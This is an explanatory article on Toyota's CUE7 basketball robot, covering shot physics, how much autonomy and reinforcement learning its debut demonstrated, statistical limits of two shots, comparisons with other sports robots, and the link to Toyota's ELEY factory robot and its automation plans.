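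CUE7's best release angle depends on how its throws vary. If its joints control direction well but changes in battery voltage affect the speed of the ball, it should shoot more steeply than a player. Ticong describes a high arc but gives no angle, and Toyota has not published one.

### Backspin and shots that touch the rim

Backspin helps when the ball hits the rim. In Discover's *Physics Proves It*, Brancazio explains that friction between a backspinning ball and the rim reduces the ball's forward speed, so the ball is more likely to drop in than bounce away.

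Backspin makes the underside of the ball move forward faster than the ball itself. At three turns a second, the underside of the example ball moves about 2.3 m/s faster than the ball's horizontal speed of 4.3 m/s, so there is more sliding for friction to oppose. If the ball landed on a flat surface and stopped sliding before it bounced away, it would keep a forward speed of about 1.7 m/s, compared with 2.6 m/s without spin. The bounce off a curved rim is more complicated, but friction still reduces the ball's forward speed.

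Okubo and Hubbard modelled these contacts in *Dynamics of the basketball shot with application to the free throw* (2006). They calculated the ball's motion and rotation in three dimensions, with separate equations for free flight and for contact with the rim, the backboard and the bridge between them. The model allowed the ball to squash and to either slip or grip. More backspin, lower air pressure in the ball and an underhand throw each increased the share of shots that went in.

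Tran and Silverberg recommended spinning the ball at up to three turns a second, which gives it nearly three turns on its way to the hoop. They also advised aiming towards the back of the ring, probably partly because a slightly long shot can still drop in off the back of the rim or the backboard, while a short one tends to bounce back towards the shooter.

### What a tall, repeatable machine changes

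Tran and Silverberg found that a higher release is better as long as it does not make the shot less consistent. PBS's *Could the Physics of Free Throws Have Won the Cavs the Finals?* lists a release height of 7 feet as part of the perfect free throw, but Tran and Silverberg assumed that height for their player, and a taller shooter can do better with a higher release.

The gain from a higher release is fairly small, however. With the same 52-degree launch, raising the release from 2.134 m to 2.3 m widens the clean margin from about 4 cm to 5 cm on each side. If CUE7 stretched its arms and let go at 2.6 m, the margin would be about 6 cm. A higher release also needs slightly less speed, because the ball doesn't have to rise as far.

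Repeatability matters more. A shooter would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent to have even a one-in-two chance of matching CUE3's run of 2,020 free throws. If all those shots followed the 52-degree path in the example and had to go in without touching the rim, their release speed could typically vary by only about 1 cm/s. CUE3 probably had more leeway, because some of its shots may have touched the rim and dropped in.

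Advice for a 70 per cent shooter may therefore not suit a robot this consistent. If the ball almost never touches the rim, the robot gains little from backspin and should aim for the middle of the clean range instead of the back of the ring. CUE7 can rock on its wheels as it throws and has not yet shown that it is consistent enough to do this.

A machine can also correct a constant error more easily than a person. If every shot lands 10 cm long, lowering the launch speed by 1 per cent fixes them all. In the Red Bull interview, Nomi listed precision, repeatable motion and a lack of mental distress among CUE6's strengths, but added that robots have few advantages overall. The ball's bounciness, the temperature and the venue all change, and he was impressed by how well people adapt.

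### Whether CUE7 learned its shot

Fox News reports that CUE7 learned to shoot through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Toyota has confirmed that the robot's control system includes reinforcement learning, but not that this method produced the shot.

Toyota's published statements tie the new training more closely to other skills than to shooting. Toyota Times wrote that "in addition to shooting baskets", the team taught CUE7 to move around the court and dribble, which implies that the series could already shoot. In the company's interview about reinforcement learning, Toyota's researchers say dribbling is the skill they want to bring to CUE. The computer supplier リョーサン菱洋 also mentions only dribbling when it describes the research behind its order.

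Other statements are easier to reconcile with a learned shot. Nomi told Fox News that the team started again from scratch and "made full use of AI", and that work could include the throw. He also called the debut a chance to validate "a reinforcement-learning-based robot" in an uncertain environment, but that description would fit even if reinforcement learning controlled only the balance and the dribble.

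"Trial and error" could also refer to Bayesian optimization, which CUE6's engineers used for its record throw. Toyota calls this "throwing learning", although it is not reinforcement learning. The team could have used the same method for CUE7's arms and a learned policy for its balance. That method would suit a free throw, which always starts from about the same distance and requires choosing only a few numbers well.

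Reinforcement learning would need far more practice. At CUE3's pace of about one free throw every 12 seconds, a million real shots would take more than four months without a break. If CUE7 learned its throw through reinforcement learning, it almost certainly practiced mostly in simulation, as Toyota's test platform did for dribbling.

The robot's human-like shooting motion is weak evidence that it learned the shot. Fox News reports that Toyota trained the system on human motion data, and Seisanzai Japan noted a smooth lift and follow-through. Training that rewarded the robot for resembling a recorded player could produce such a motion, but engineers could also produce it by designing a smooth path for each joint.

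Toyota had earlier tried to copy a player's shot from videos of Alex Kirk, but the movements put too much torque on the robot's knees and it could not hold its posture, Nomi said in the Red Bull interview. The robot ended up with a shot that suited its body. CUE7's training could still have used human data, because reinforcement learning can reward a robot for moving like a person while penalising it for falling or overloading a motor.

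On this evidence, reinforcement learning very likely helped CUE7 stay upright during the free throw, but whether it also shaped the throw remains open.

### Whether it corrects itself after a miss

The claim that the robot corrects itself after each miss was already made about CUE6. heise online's *Toyota's humanoid robot achieves Guinness record in basketball long throw* reports that CUE6 readjusted automatically after its first record attempt hit the rim. Chris Matthews, a shooting coach known as Lethal Shooter, told Hunter that CUE6 never misses and that it recalibrates itself if it does. But in the same article, Nomi agreed that missed shots had been one of the team's struggles.

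A camera could measure where the ball crossed the level of the hoop, and the program could then change the speed of the next throw without retraining. However, Toyota does not mention such a correction in its account of CUE6's throw, and engineers could also have changed the settings between attempts.

Correcting every error in full would also make some shots worse. Full correction works when the error is constant, such as a distance reading that is always 10 cm too long. If the errors are random, the last one doesn't help predict the next, so correcting for it adds a second error to the throw. If shots scattered around the centre of the hoop with a standard deviation of 4 cm, correcting fully after each shot would raise this to 5.7 cm and reduce the share of clean shots from about 80 per cent to 64 per cent. A better program would average several shots or make only part of each correction.

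The debut offered no test of the claim, because CUE7 did not try its missed three-pointer again.

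## What the demonstration does and does not show

Reports describe only two shots by CUE7 at its debut, and they don't make clear how much of the demonstration the robot performed on its own. Fox News and NDTV both used the phrase "without any human input". This could mean that nobody steered the robot while it moved, that nobody programmed its movements by hand, that nobody chose what it did and when, or that nobody helped it before, between or after its actions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these interpretations than for others.

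### Four meanings of "without any human input"

The claim that nobody steered the robot has the most support, at least for the moments when it had the ball. Fox News makes this claim about standing up, dribbling and shooting, and NDTV makes it about fetching a ball, dribbling and shooting. Neither makes it about the drive across the court.

A person could not have balanced CUE7 by remote control. In the pendulum example, the tilt nearly doubles in a quarter of a second, about as long as people take to react to something they see. But an operator could have set the robot's speed and direction with a joystick while the program kept it upright. Seisanzai Japan describes a controller that plans its own paths, so CUE7 probably did not need an operator to steer it, but Toyota has not said whether it used one. リョーサン菱洋 describes autonomy in Toyota's research on dribbling, not in the show.

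An engineer probably did not write the dribble joint by joint. If Toyota trained CUE7 the way its researchers trained their test platform, people decided what the dribble should look like and the program learned how to produce it. NDTV contrasts this with CUE6, which it says used AI for limited functions such as adjusting the power of a shot, while people programmed most of its movements. That contrast may not hold for CUE7's free throw, since Toyota has not said how the robot learned it.

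За рулем and Beas both report that CUE7 celebrates its baskets, but this may not show that the robot can detect when it has scored. Engineers could easily store a fixed victory gesture. Detecting that the ball went in is harder, and За рулем does not say whether CUE7 does this with its cameras or a person starts the celebration.

People chose the task and scheduled the performance for half-time, and they presumably decided that CUE7 would dribble, then shoot a free throw, then a three-pointer. CUE7 may have started each step itself, followed a timed sequence or waited for a signal from staff.

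The reports give the least detail about preparation and human help. Earlier robots needed a lot of preparation, so it would be useful to know how long the engineers worked on CUE7 in the arena beforehand, whether they entered the position of the basket, and who gave the robot the ball. If people placed the ball in its hands and triggered the shot, its free throw was "assisted" in the same sense as CUE3's record. No report mentions a fall, so the demonstration does not show whether the robot can get up unaided.

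### How much two shots can prove

Suppose that every free throw goes in with the same probability p, regardless of what happened on the others. The probability of making n shots out of n is then pⁿ. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval leaves out any value of p so low that a perfect run would happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time. The lowest value it keeps therefore satisfies:

pⁿ = 0.025, or p = 0.025^(1/n)

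With one basket in one attempt, p could be as low as 2.5 per cent. By this standard, the debut doesn't rule out a robot that misses 39 out of 40 free throws. With 2,020 baskets in 2,020 attempts, the lower limit is 99.8 per cent. The table also includes two results with misses, which need a slightly longer version of the same calculation.

| Robot and shot | Made | 95% interval for the true success rate |
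| --- | --- | --- |
| CUE7, free throw at its debut | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| CUE7, three-pointer at its debut | 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| CUE3, three-pointers for reporters, April 2019 | 5 of 8 | 24% to 91% |
| CUE3, record free throws, May 2019 | 2,020 of 2,020 | 99.8% to 100% |

The two intervals for CUE7 overlap almost completely, so the debut does not establish that three-pointers are harder for the robot than free throws. The physics of the throw is a much better reason to think they are.

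One basket is still some evidence of the robot's accuracy. A robot that makes 90 per cent of its free throws is 1.8 times as likely to make a given one as a robot that makes 50 per cent. Someone who thought before the show that CUE7's rate was either 50 or 90 per cent, with equal probability, should have raised the chance of the higher rate to 64 per cent after the basket. Raising the lower limit above 90 per cent would take 36 baskets in a row, or about seven minutes of shooting at CUE3's pace.

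The row for CUE3's eight three-pointers shows how misleading a short demonstration can be. Inquirer Technology reported that the robot hardly ever missed, but also described three misses. The engineers said this was worse than usual, and they could well have been right, because a robot that makes 90 per cent of its three-pointers will occasionally make only five out of eight.

Even the interval for the 2,020 free throws is too narrow for most purposes, because the shots were not really independent. One robot took them all at one basket, with one set of adjustments. A bad adjustment affects every later shot, which is how CUE2 could miss 30 in a row. The lower limit of 99.8 per cent applies only to CUE3 as its engineers had set it up that day. As evidence that a new set-up in a different hall would work as well, the record is closer to one success in one attempt.

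The earlier records are also little evidence of what CUE7 can do, because it is a very different machine. *Toyota CUE7* (Müller, 2026) makes the common mistake of crediting the new robot with CUE6's long shot. Three days after its debut, CUE7's public record was one basket and one miss.

Seisanzai Japan reports that CUE7 shoots worse than CUE6, but the miss doesn't prove it. CUE6 also missed shots, including its first attempt at the long-distance record. If CUE6 made 95 per cent of its free throws and CUE7 made 90 per cent, the team would need about 430 shots from each robot to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At CUE3's pace, that would take each robot nearly an hour and a half. The reported difference is physically plausible, and the team may have measured both robots' accuracy in practice, but Toyota has not published any such figures.

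### The arena as a test

Nomi told Fox News that the uncertainty of an arena makes it a valuable place to test a learned controller, and there is good reason to think so. A policy trained in simulation can fail for reasons its designers did not think to simulate, and an arena has many possible causes of failure. The floor may grip the wheels differently than the laboratory floor does. Spotlights and a moving crowd can confuse a camera that has to find a ball several times a second.

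A live show is also better evidence than an edited video because Toyota could not choose which attempts the audience saw. Around 8,400 people saw the robot miss its three-pointer. Stuff, which judged the robot from a short television clip, guessed that Toyota was unlikely to show its mistakes.

Still, the arena was more predictable than it could have been. It belonged to Toyota's own project, and the company's earlier robots had rehearsed before their shows. If CUE7 did too, the engineers could have corrected for the floor and the lighting in advance. The robot also performed only the actions the engineers had chosen for it. Nobody pushed it, passed it the ball or stood in its way.

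Staying upright was probably the most demanding part of the show, though it attracted the least comment. CUE7 could have fallen at any moment, so every second on its wheels tested its balance policy. But a short show cannot establish that falls are rare. If, for example, the robot spent five minutes on its wheels without falling, its true rate could still be as high as about one fall every 80 seconds, by the same standard as before.

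Stuff was more sceptical. It praised the upper body but found that the movement was a little too deliberate and that the robot did not seem reactive yet. It suggested that Toyota could choreograph a convincing match, but a single miss would wreck the programming.

CUE7 could not balance or dribble for long just by replaying stored movements. Smooth, deliberate movement is weak evidence of how the robot would respond to a problem, because a good controller also produces it when nothing goes wrong.

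But Stuff is right about a different kind of reaction. Correcting a tilt or meeting a bouncing ball means carrying out a chosen action despite small disturbances. A basketball player also has to change the action itself, for example by passing when a defender blocks the shot. The half-time show did not require such a decision, and Toyota has not described a program in CUE7 that could make one.

The team could run simple tests of how well the robot copes with disturbances, such as giving it a slightly flat ball without adjusting the program, pushing it while it dribbles, or moving the basket between shots. Toyota's researchers have shown their legged test platform recovering its balance after a disturbance, but the company has not published a similar test of CUE7.

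### Appearances and reports after April

The robot's next scheduled appearance was at ROBOT TECHNOLOGY JAPAN, held from 11 to 13 June 2026 at Aichi Sky Expo, near Nagoya. The organiser's *Final Report* (News Digest Publishing, 2026) lists Toyota's "AI Basketball Robot 'CUE'" in an area of games and hands-on activities, including basketball shooting. The listing does not give the robot's generation, but it was very probably CUE7, because Seisanzai Japan had announced CUE7 for the same area less than a week before the opening.

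The exhibition drew 47,107 visitors over three days, more than five times the crowd at the April game. However, only 6.5 per cent of survey respondents gave the activity area as a reason for coming. On the last day, Nomi gave a seminar on humanoid development at the Frontier Research Center.

News Digest Publishing gives no count of shots or baskets. Three days of shooting could have produced far better evidence than the debut. For example, 90 baskets in 100 attempts would have narrowed the interval for the robot's success rate to between 82 and 95 per cent. Neither За рулем in August nor リョーサン菱洋 in October describes a further performance.

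In August, Beas wrote that Toyota was already preparing CUE7's next challenge, facing humans. A few days earlier, За рулем reported that the company planned a version with fully human-like hands that could interact with people on the court. The two reports may share a source, since both give the robot's weight as 78 kg instead of Toyota's 74 kg and both mention its celebrations. За рулем credits another Russian website, and neither report names anyone at Toyota.

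If "facing humans" means another shooting contest, the plan is also less new than it sounds. The first CUE beat two people in a shooting contest, and according to Toyota's timeline, CUE robots have played against professional and college players on several television programmes. A game of one-on-one, with a defender trying to take the ball, would be a far bigger step, and the goals that Nomi gave Seisanzai Japan in June do not include it.

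### What CUE7 cannot do yet

Nomi said CUE7 still cannot dribble on the run or catch passes. In the longer term, the team aims to bring each basketball movement closer to human level.

Dribbling on the run is difficult because the robot has to push the ball to where its hand will be at the next touch. At 2 m/s, with 0.7 seconds between touches, that point is 1.4 m ahead. If the robot travels 10 per cent slower than expected, the ball comes up 14 cm too far forward. The self-balancing base adds to the difficulty because it prevents CUE7 from braking suddenly to let the ball catch up. The robot's program therefore has to plan the push and the change of speed together.

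A pass raises a different problem because someone else decides when the ball arrives. A pass thrown from 5 m away at 8 m/s reaches the robot in about 0.6 seconds, and a camera delay of 50 milliseconds would put the program's estimate of the ball's position off by 40 cm. Stopping a 0.6 kg ball at that speed, 1.3 m above the floor, would tip the simplified robot backward at about 3 degrees per second. The free throw in the earlier example has the same effect, but the robot can prepare for that recoil before it shoots, whereas with a pass it has to estimate the ball's speed and height first.

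Stuff lists catching among the things CUE7's hands allow it to do. If that refers to the robot gathering its own dribble, it does not conflict with what Nomi said. Gathering a dribble is easier than catching a pass because the robot bounced the ball itself and can predict roughly when it will come back.

### Robots that already play against opponents

Robots in other sports have gone further in responding to a ball played by someone else. *HITTER* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a Unitree G1 whose longest table tennis rally with a person lasted 106 consecutive shots. The system's design resembles what Toyota has disclosed about CUE7. A planner predicts the ball's path and sets where and when the racket should meet it, and a policy trained partly on human movements moves the body. This combination of planning and learning can therefore cope with a ball that another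 player hits, although the G1 had the advantage of motion-capture cameras around the table to track the ball. The 106 shots can't go into the formula for CUE3's record, because they were the G1's longest rally and the record came from a single official attempt.

Match results are a better measure of play against opponents. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested a table tennis robot, an arm on rails, in 29 matches against people of different skill levels. It won 13, including every match against a beginner, and lost every match against advanced players. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate is about 26 to 64 per cent, but the breakdown by skill level is more useful because the overall rate depends on who the robot played.

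Football robots also have to deal with teammates. *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports the first match between two full teams of humanoids, held at an annual international robot competition. B-Human from Bremen played HTWK Robots from Leipzig. Both teams used robots designed by Booster Robotics, so they competed largely on software. Each robot had to respond to a ball that 21 others could move.

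Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026) describes one way to train for this. Skild AI, a robotics company, used self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and the engineers don't have to write down every situation a player might meet. The training began with drills based on human movements, much like Toyota's dribble, then moved to self-play aimed at scoring. The simulated play totalled more than 140 years, roughly 200 times the 250 days that one group used to teach a simulated player five basketball skills. Skild then had the system play on real robots.

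Toyota could take a similar route once CUE7 can move with the ball, but basketball against people would be more dangerous than these examples. A table separates the players in table tennis, and the robots at RoboCup played only each other. In one-on-one basketball, a person would share a few square metres with a 74 kg machine that has to keep driving its wheels to stay upright. In a shooting contest, the person and the robot could take turns at a safe distance.

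## From the basketball court to Toyota's factories

Toyota also wants robots to work beside people in its car plants. It is developing a work robot called ELEY, and in November 2026 it announced a robotics division. The technology transfers to factory robots that Toyota has described come from a project other than CUE7, though people often claim that CUE7's technology will be used in such robots.

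### What Toyota says CUE is for

Toyota has given several reasons for building basketball robots, and car production is not among them. In 2022, Toyota Times wrote that the goal had never been to promote Toyota's technology. Nomi said the team wanted to give back to the basketball community that had supported it. He had also hoped that trying different approaches would help the engineers grow and benefit their regular work. Still, a robot that performs in a Toyota arena for a Toyota company's team promotes the carmaker.

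In a later interview with its researchers about reinforcement learning, Toyota presents the work as a way to bring humanoid robots into practical use in society. Morita wants a general-purpose control framework, and Ito wants CUE to play with the dynamism of a professional, but neither mentions factories.

The Frontier Research Center as a whole does envision robots in factories. Toyota's *Changing the Future Through Gentle Touch*, an interview with the ELEY researcher Toshihide Yamada, describes a future in which robots work alongside people in settings that include production sites. The idea that CUE7 will lead to factory robots therefore has some basis, but it combines Toyota's statements about different machines.

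### A robot built to touch things

ELEY has two arms on a wheeled base that can move in any direction. According to Toyota, it weighs 50 kg and occupies about 48 by 45 cm of floor. Its height adjusts from 94 cm to 162 cm so it can pick things up from the floor or reach a high shelf. The name stands for "Embodied Learning robot for Enhanced Yield".

The design grew out of the Human Support Robot (HSR), a household helper that Toyota unveiled in 2012. The HSR could fetch objects, but if its reach was slightly off target, unexpected forces from contact could damage its arm. Yamada's team wanted joints that would give way when pushed, a property called backdrivability.

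Most robot arms resist being pushed because they combine a small, fast motor with a high gear ratio. If the ratio is N, turning the joint by hand spins the motor N times as fast, and the gears multiply the motor's resistance by N on the way back. The motor's inertia, J, therefore feels much larger at the joint:

J(joint) = N² J

Suppose a motor has an inertia of 0.00003 kg·m² and a gear ratio of 100. At the joint, its inertia becomes 0.3 kg·m², about the same as that of a straight 2.5 kg arm 60 cm long. The motor therefore doubles the effort needed to set the arm moving. A larger motor with ten times the inertia but a gear ratio of 10 would add a tenth as much inertia at the joint.

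ELEY uses this second arrangement, known as quasi-direct drive, in every joint, with gear ratios of 10 or less. Because the ratios are so low, each motor has to produce more torque itself. An early prototype could press a cup onto the floor and open a door by its handle without large forces building up, but it was not accurate or reliable enough. For ELEY, the engineers removed the wires and resin belts from the drive to improve accuracy.

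Toyota was working on how robots handle physical contact before ELEY. Toyota's *Researching* describes an earlier robot arm from the same centre that controls the forces on the arm and its fingers. The centre presented some of the results at a robotics conference in 2022.

Yamada names three areas in which ELEY still trails the world's leading technology: reliability over long hours, returning to the same position every time, and the data systems that support its learning. The first two matter a great deal in a factory. A robot that does one task a minute for 16 hours a day makes 960 attempts, so with a success rate of 99 per cent it would fail about ten times.

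### How people teach it

ELEY learns by imitating people. A worker puts on aids shaped like ELEY's two-fingered grippers and repeats a task while the robot observes, according to a September 2026 Nikkei Asia report that 李 relays in *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化*. In mid-September, ELEY folded T-shirts at Toyota's European headquarters, reportedly with near-perfect accuracy after two weeks and about 1,500 training runs. 李's article does not give the number of failures or specify whether the runs were human demonstrations or the robot's own attempts.

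The finger-shaped aids probably make the demonstrations easier to use, because the gripper can copy movements made with them. A bare hand can hold cloth in ways that two fingers can't. Recorded movements also need less conversion for ELEY than they would for a robot as tall as CUE7. Toyota gave ELEY human-like joints, including shoulder blades, and matched its joint spacing and arm thickness to those of an average Japanese man.

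A standard way to learn from demonstrations is to record what the robot would see at each moment, o, and what the person did, a. Training then adjusts the policy π so that its actions match the person's as closely as possible:

minimise Σ ‖π(oₖ) − aₖ‖², summing over all recorded moments k

Toyota has not published ELEY's exact method. 今泉 (2026) says in a Japanese business blog post, *「トヨタロボティクス」追記版*, that ELEY relies on large behaviour models developed by Toyota's US research institute. These models are policies that learn many tasks from demonstrations. Yamada does not mention them in the interview.

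Toyota's dribbling research also used recordings of people, but the program still had to find the motor commands in simulation. In the formula above, the recording supplies the actions directly, so no simulator is needed. This helps with a T-shirt, because cloth folds in too many ways to simulate easily.

A policy trained only to imitate good demonstrations has no examples of what to do after a mistake. If the cloth slips, the robot may move further and further from anything in its training data. Yamada plans to use both successes and failures as training data, which should help.

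### What could carry over

CUE7 and ELEY both have wheels and two arms, but Toyota built them for very different kinds of contact:

| | CUE7 | ELEY | Use of CUE7's approach on ELEY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 2.2 m, 74 kg | 0.94–1.62 m, 50 kg | None |
| Base | Two wheels that must keep balancing | Wheeled base that moves in any direction | Little |
| Hands | Hold, bounce and throw a ball | Two-fingered grippers | Little |
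| Contact | Brief pushes on a ball | Sustained contact with objects | Little |
| Motors | Type not published | Quasi-direct drive | Modelling them for simulation |
| Training | Includes reinforcement learning | Imitation of people | Simulated practice for some tasks |
| Moving objects | Must track a fast ball | Mostly slower objects | Allowing for camera delay |

Toyota's method of fitting a simulated motor to a real one would work on almost any electric joint. It might be easier on ELEY, because low gear ratios usually leave less friction to model. But the method is useful only if ELEY trains in simulation, and Yamada did not say in the interview that it does. Simulated practice would work better for tasks with rigid parts, such as pushing a peg into a hole, than for folding cloth.

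Measuring a camera's delay and accounting for it in training could also help robots on a moving production line. At 0.1 m/s, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts a part 5 mm from where the robot sees it. That is far less than the error for a falling basketball, but enough for the robot to miss a tight hole.

KumiPro, a factory robot from the same research centre, can also correct such an error by touch. If the position estimated from its cameras is wrong, it uses force feedback to slide a part into a narrow gap, but a dribbling robot doesn't have time to make that kind of correction.

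The throw has no obvious use on an assembly line, and the balancing base could make assembly work harder. To press on a part with 50 N at a height of 1 m, a robot like CUE7 would have to lean forward by nearly 4 degrees, assuming its centre of mass is 1.1 m up. If the part suddenly clicked into place, the robot would start to fall forward and have to drive its wheels to recover. ELEY could resist a push of up to about 110 N at that height with its weight alone, if its wheels are near the edges of its base and its weight is centred.

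The older CUE3 may be more relevant than CUE7 to ELEY's admitted problems. For CUE3 to set its free-throw record, the engineers had to make it repeat one movement reliably for hours, as a factory robot must. But people handed CUE3 every ball, and a production robot would also need to pick up its own parts.

### The plan for 400,000 robots

Toyota's robotics plans go well beyond ELEY. *Toyota estimates factory automation could cost $6.4 billion per year from 2028*, a Reuters story on KSL from September 2026, reports that Toyota told investors it would take around 400,000 robots to automate its factories and those of its group companies and major suppliers. Modernising those factories could cost 1 trillion yen a year from 2028. Toyota did not say whether the investment would definitely go ahead or how long it would last.

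The total of 400,000 robots includes replacements for existing machines, and both humanoid and non-humanoid robots. The headline on 今泉's post, which refers to the introduction of 400,000 ELEY robots, is therefore wrong. 李 says Toyota developed all 400,000 robots itself, but 今泉, summarising Toyota's results presentation of 5 November, says they include purchased machines.

今泉 also gives the period as 2028 to 2040, which Reuters does not. That would average about 31,000 robots a year. According to 今泉, 150,000 robots would go to Toyota and its group companies and 250,000 to suppliers, while 李 assigns 150,000 to Toyota's own plants and 250,000 to group companies. 今泉's version fits the Reuters story better, because 李's leaves no robots for suppliers.

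Toyota announced the new division, Toyota Robotics, on the same day as the results. 钛媒体's *丰田设立机器人部门*, a short news item, reports that the company called robotics a key pillar of its future business and separated it from the production organisation for the first time. 今泉 reports that Toyota's chief production officer will lead the division, so the separation may be limited in practice. 今泉 adds that Toyota plans to use the robots in its own and its suppliers' factories first, before expanding into other industries and daily life.

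*Toyota launches robotics unit, leveraging factory data* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Toyota will use data from its manufacturing sites to speed up commercial deployment. Basketball can't supply that kind of data, because a recording of a dribble doesn't capture how a connector feels when it is slightly misaligned.

In *「巨艦」トヨタ、異次元の戦い続く*, a column for Nippon Broadcasting, 畑中 (2026) reports that Yoichi Miyazaki, a Toyota executive vice president, said the plan's purpose was to raise productivity and make work more fulfilling, not simply to produce robots. 今泉 guesses that the main aim is to protect jobs across Toyota's supply chain. Neither statement covers how many people would work alongside the robots or what would happen to the jobs the robots took over.

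Other carmakers have similar plans. According to KSL, Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, intends to use humanoid robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028.

### Evidence of a transfer

Research from the Frontier Research Center has reached factories, but Toyota traces that research to the HSR. Toyota says the HSR's methods for recognising objects, making decisions and carrying out movements went into KumiPro, and its navigation technology went into Potaro, a hospital delivery robot. By December 2025, KumiPro's system for picking up loose parts, which uses low-cost cameras, was already running on production lines at Toyota Motor East Japan. The company expected to introduce assembly work later.

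Toyota has not described a comparable transfer from CUE. Yamada's interview traces ELEY to the HSR and does not mention the basketball robots. Toyota's overview of its robotics research lists CUE and ELEY as separate projects. In the only transfer of methods that Toyota describes for CUE, researchers brought the dribble from their test platform to the basketball robot.

The timing also suggests that ELEY's basic design didn't come from CUE7. Toyota exhibited ELEY in December 2025, four months before CUE7's debut and at the same event as an older CUE. But the development of the two robots may have overlapped, and Toyota could still draw on CUE7 for later versions of ELEY's software.

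Work on CUE is most likely to reach Toyota's factories through people. Yamada belongs to a factory robotics group, and Ito and Morita to a humanoid robotics group, but both groups are in the centre's R-Frontier Division. Tsujimoto, who managed CUE5's control systems, worked in the same division in 2022. Toyota has not named anyone who moved from CUE to ELEY, or any part or program that the two robots share. However, engineers in the same division could easily share code or advice without Toyota announcing it.

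The more specific report that Toyota plans a factory prototype of CUE7 in 2027 is unsupported. Neither the interview about ELEY nor the one about humanoid control mentions such a machine. Yamada plans to try out ELEY, not CUE7, in conditions close to real production.
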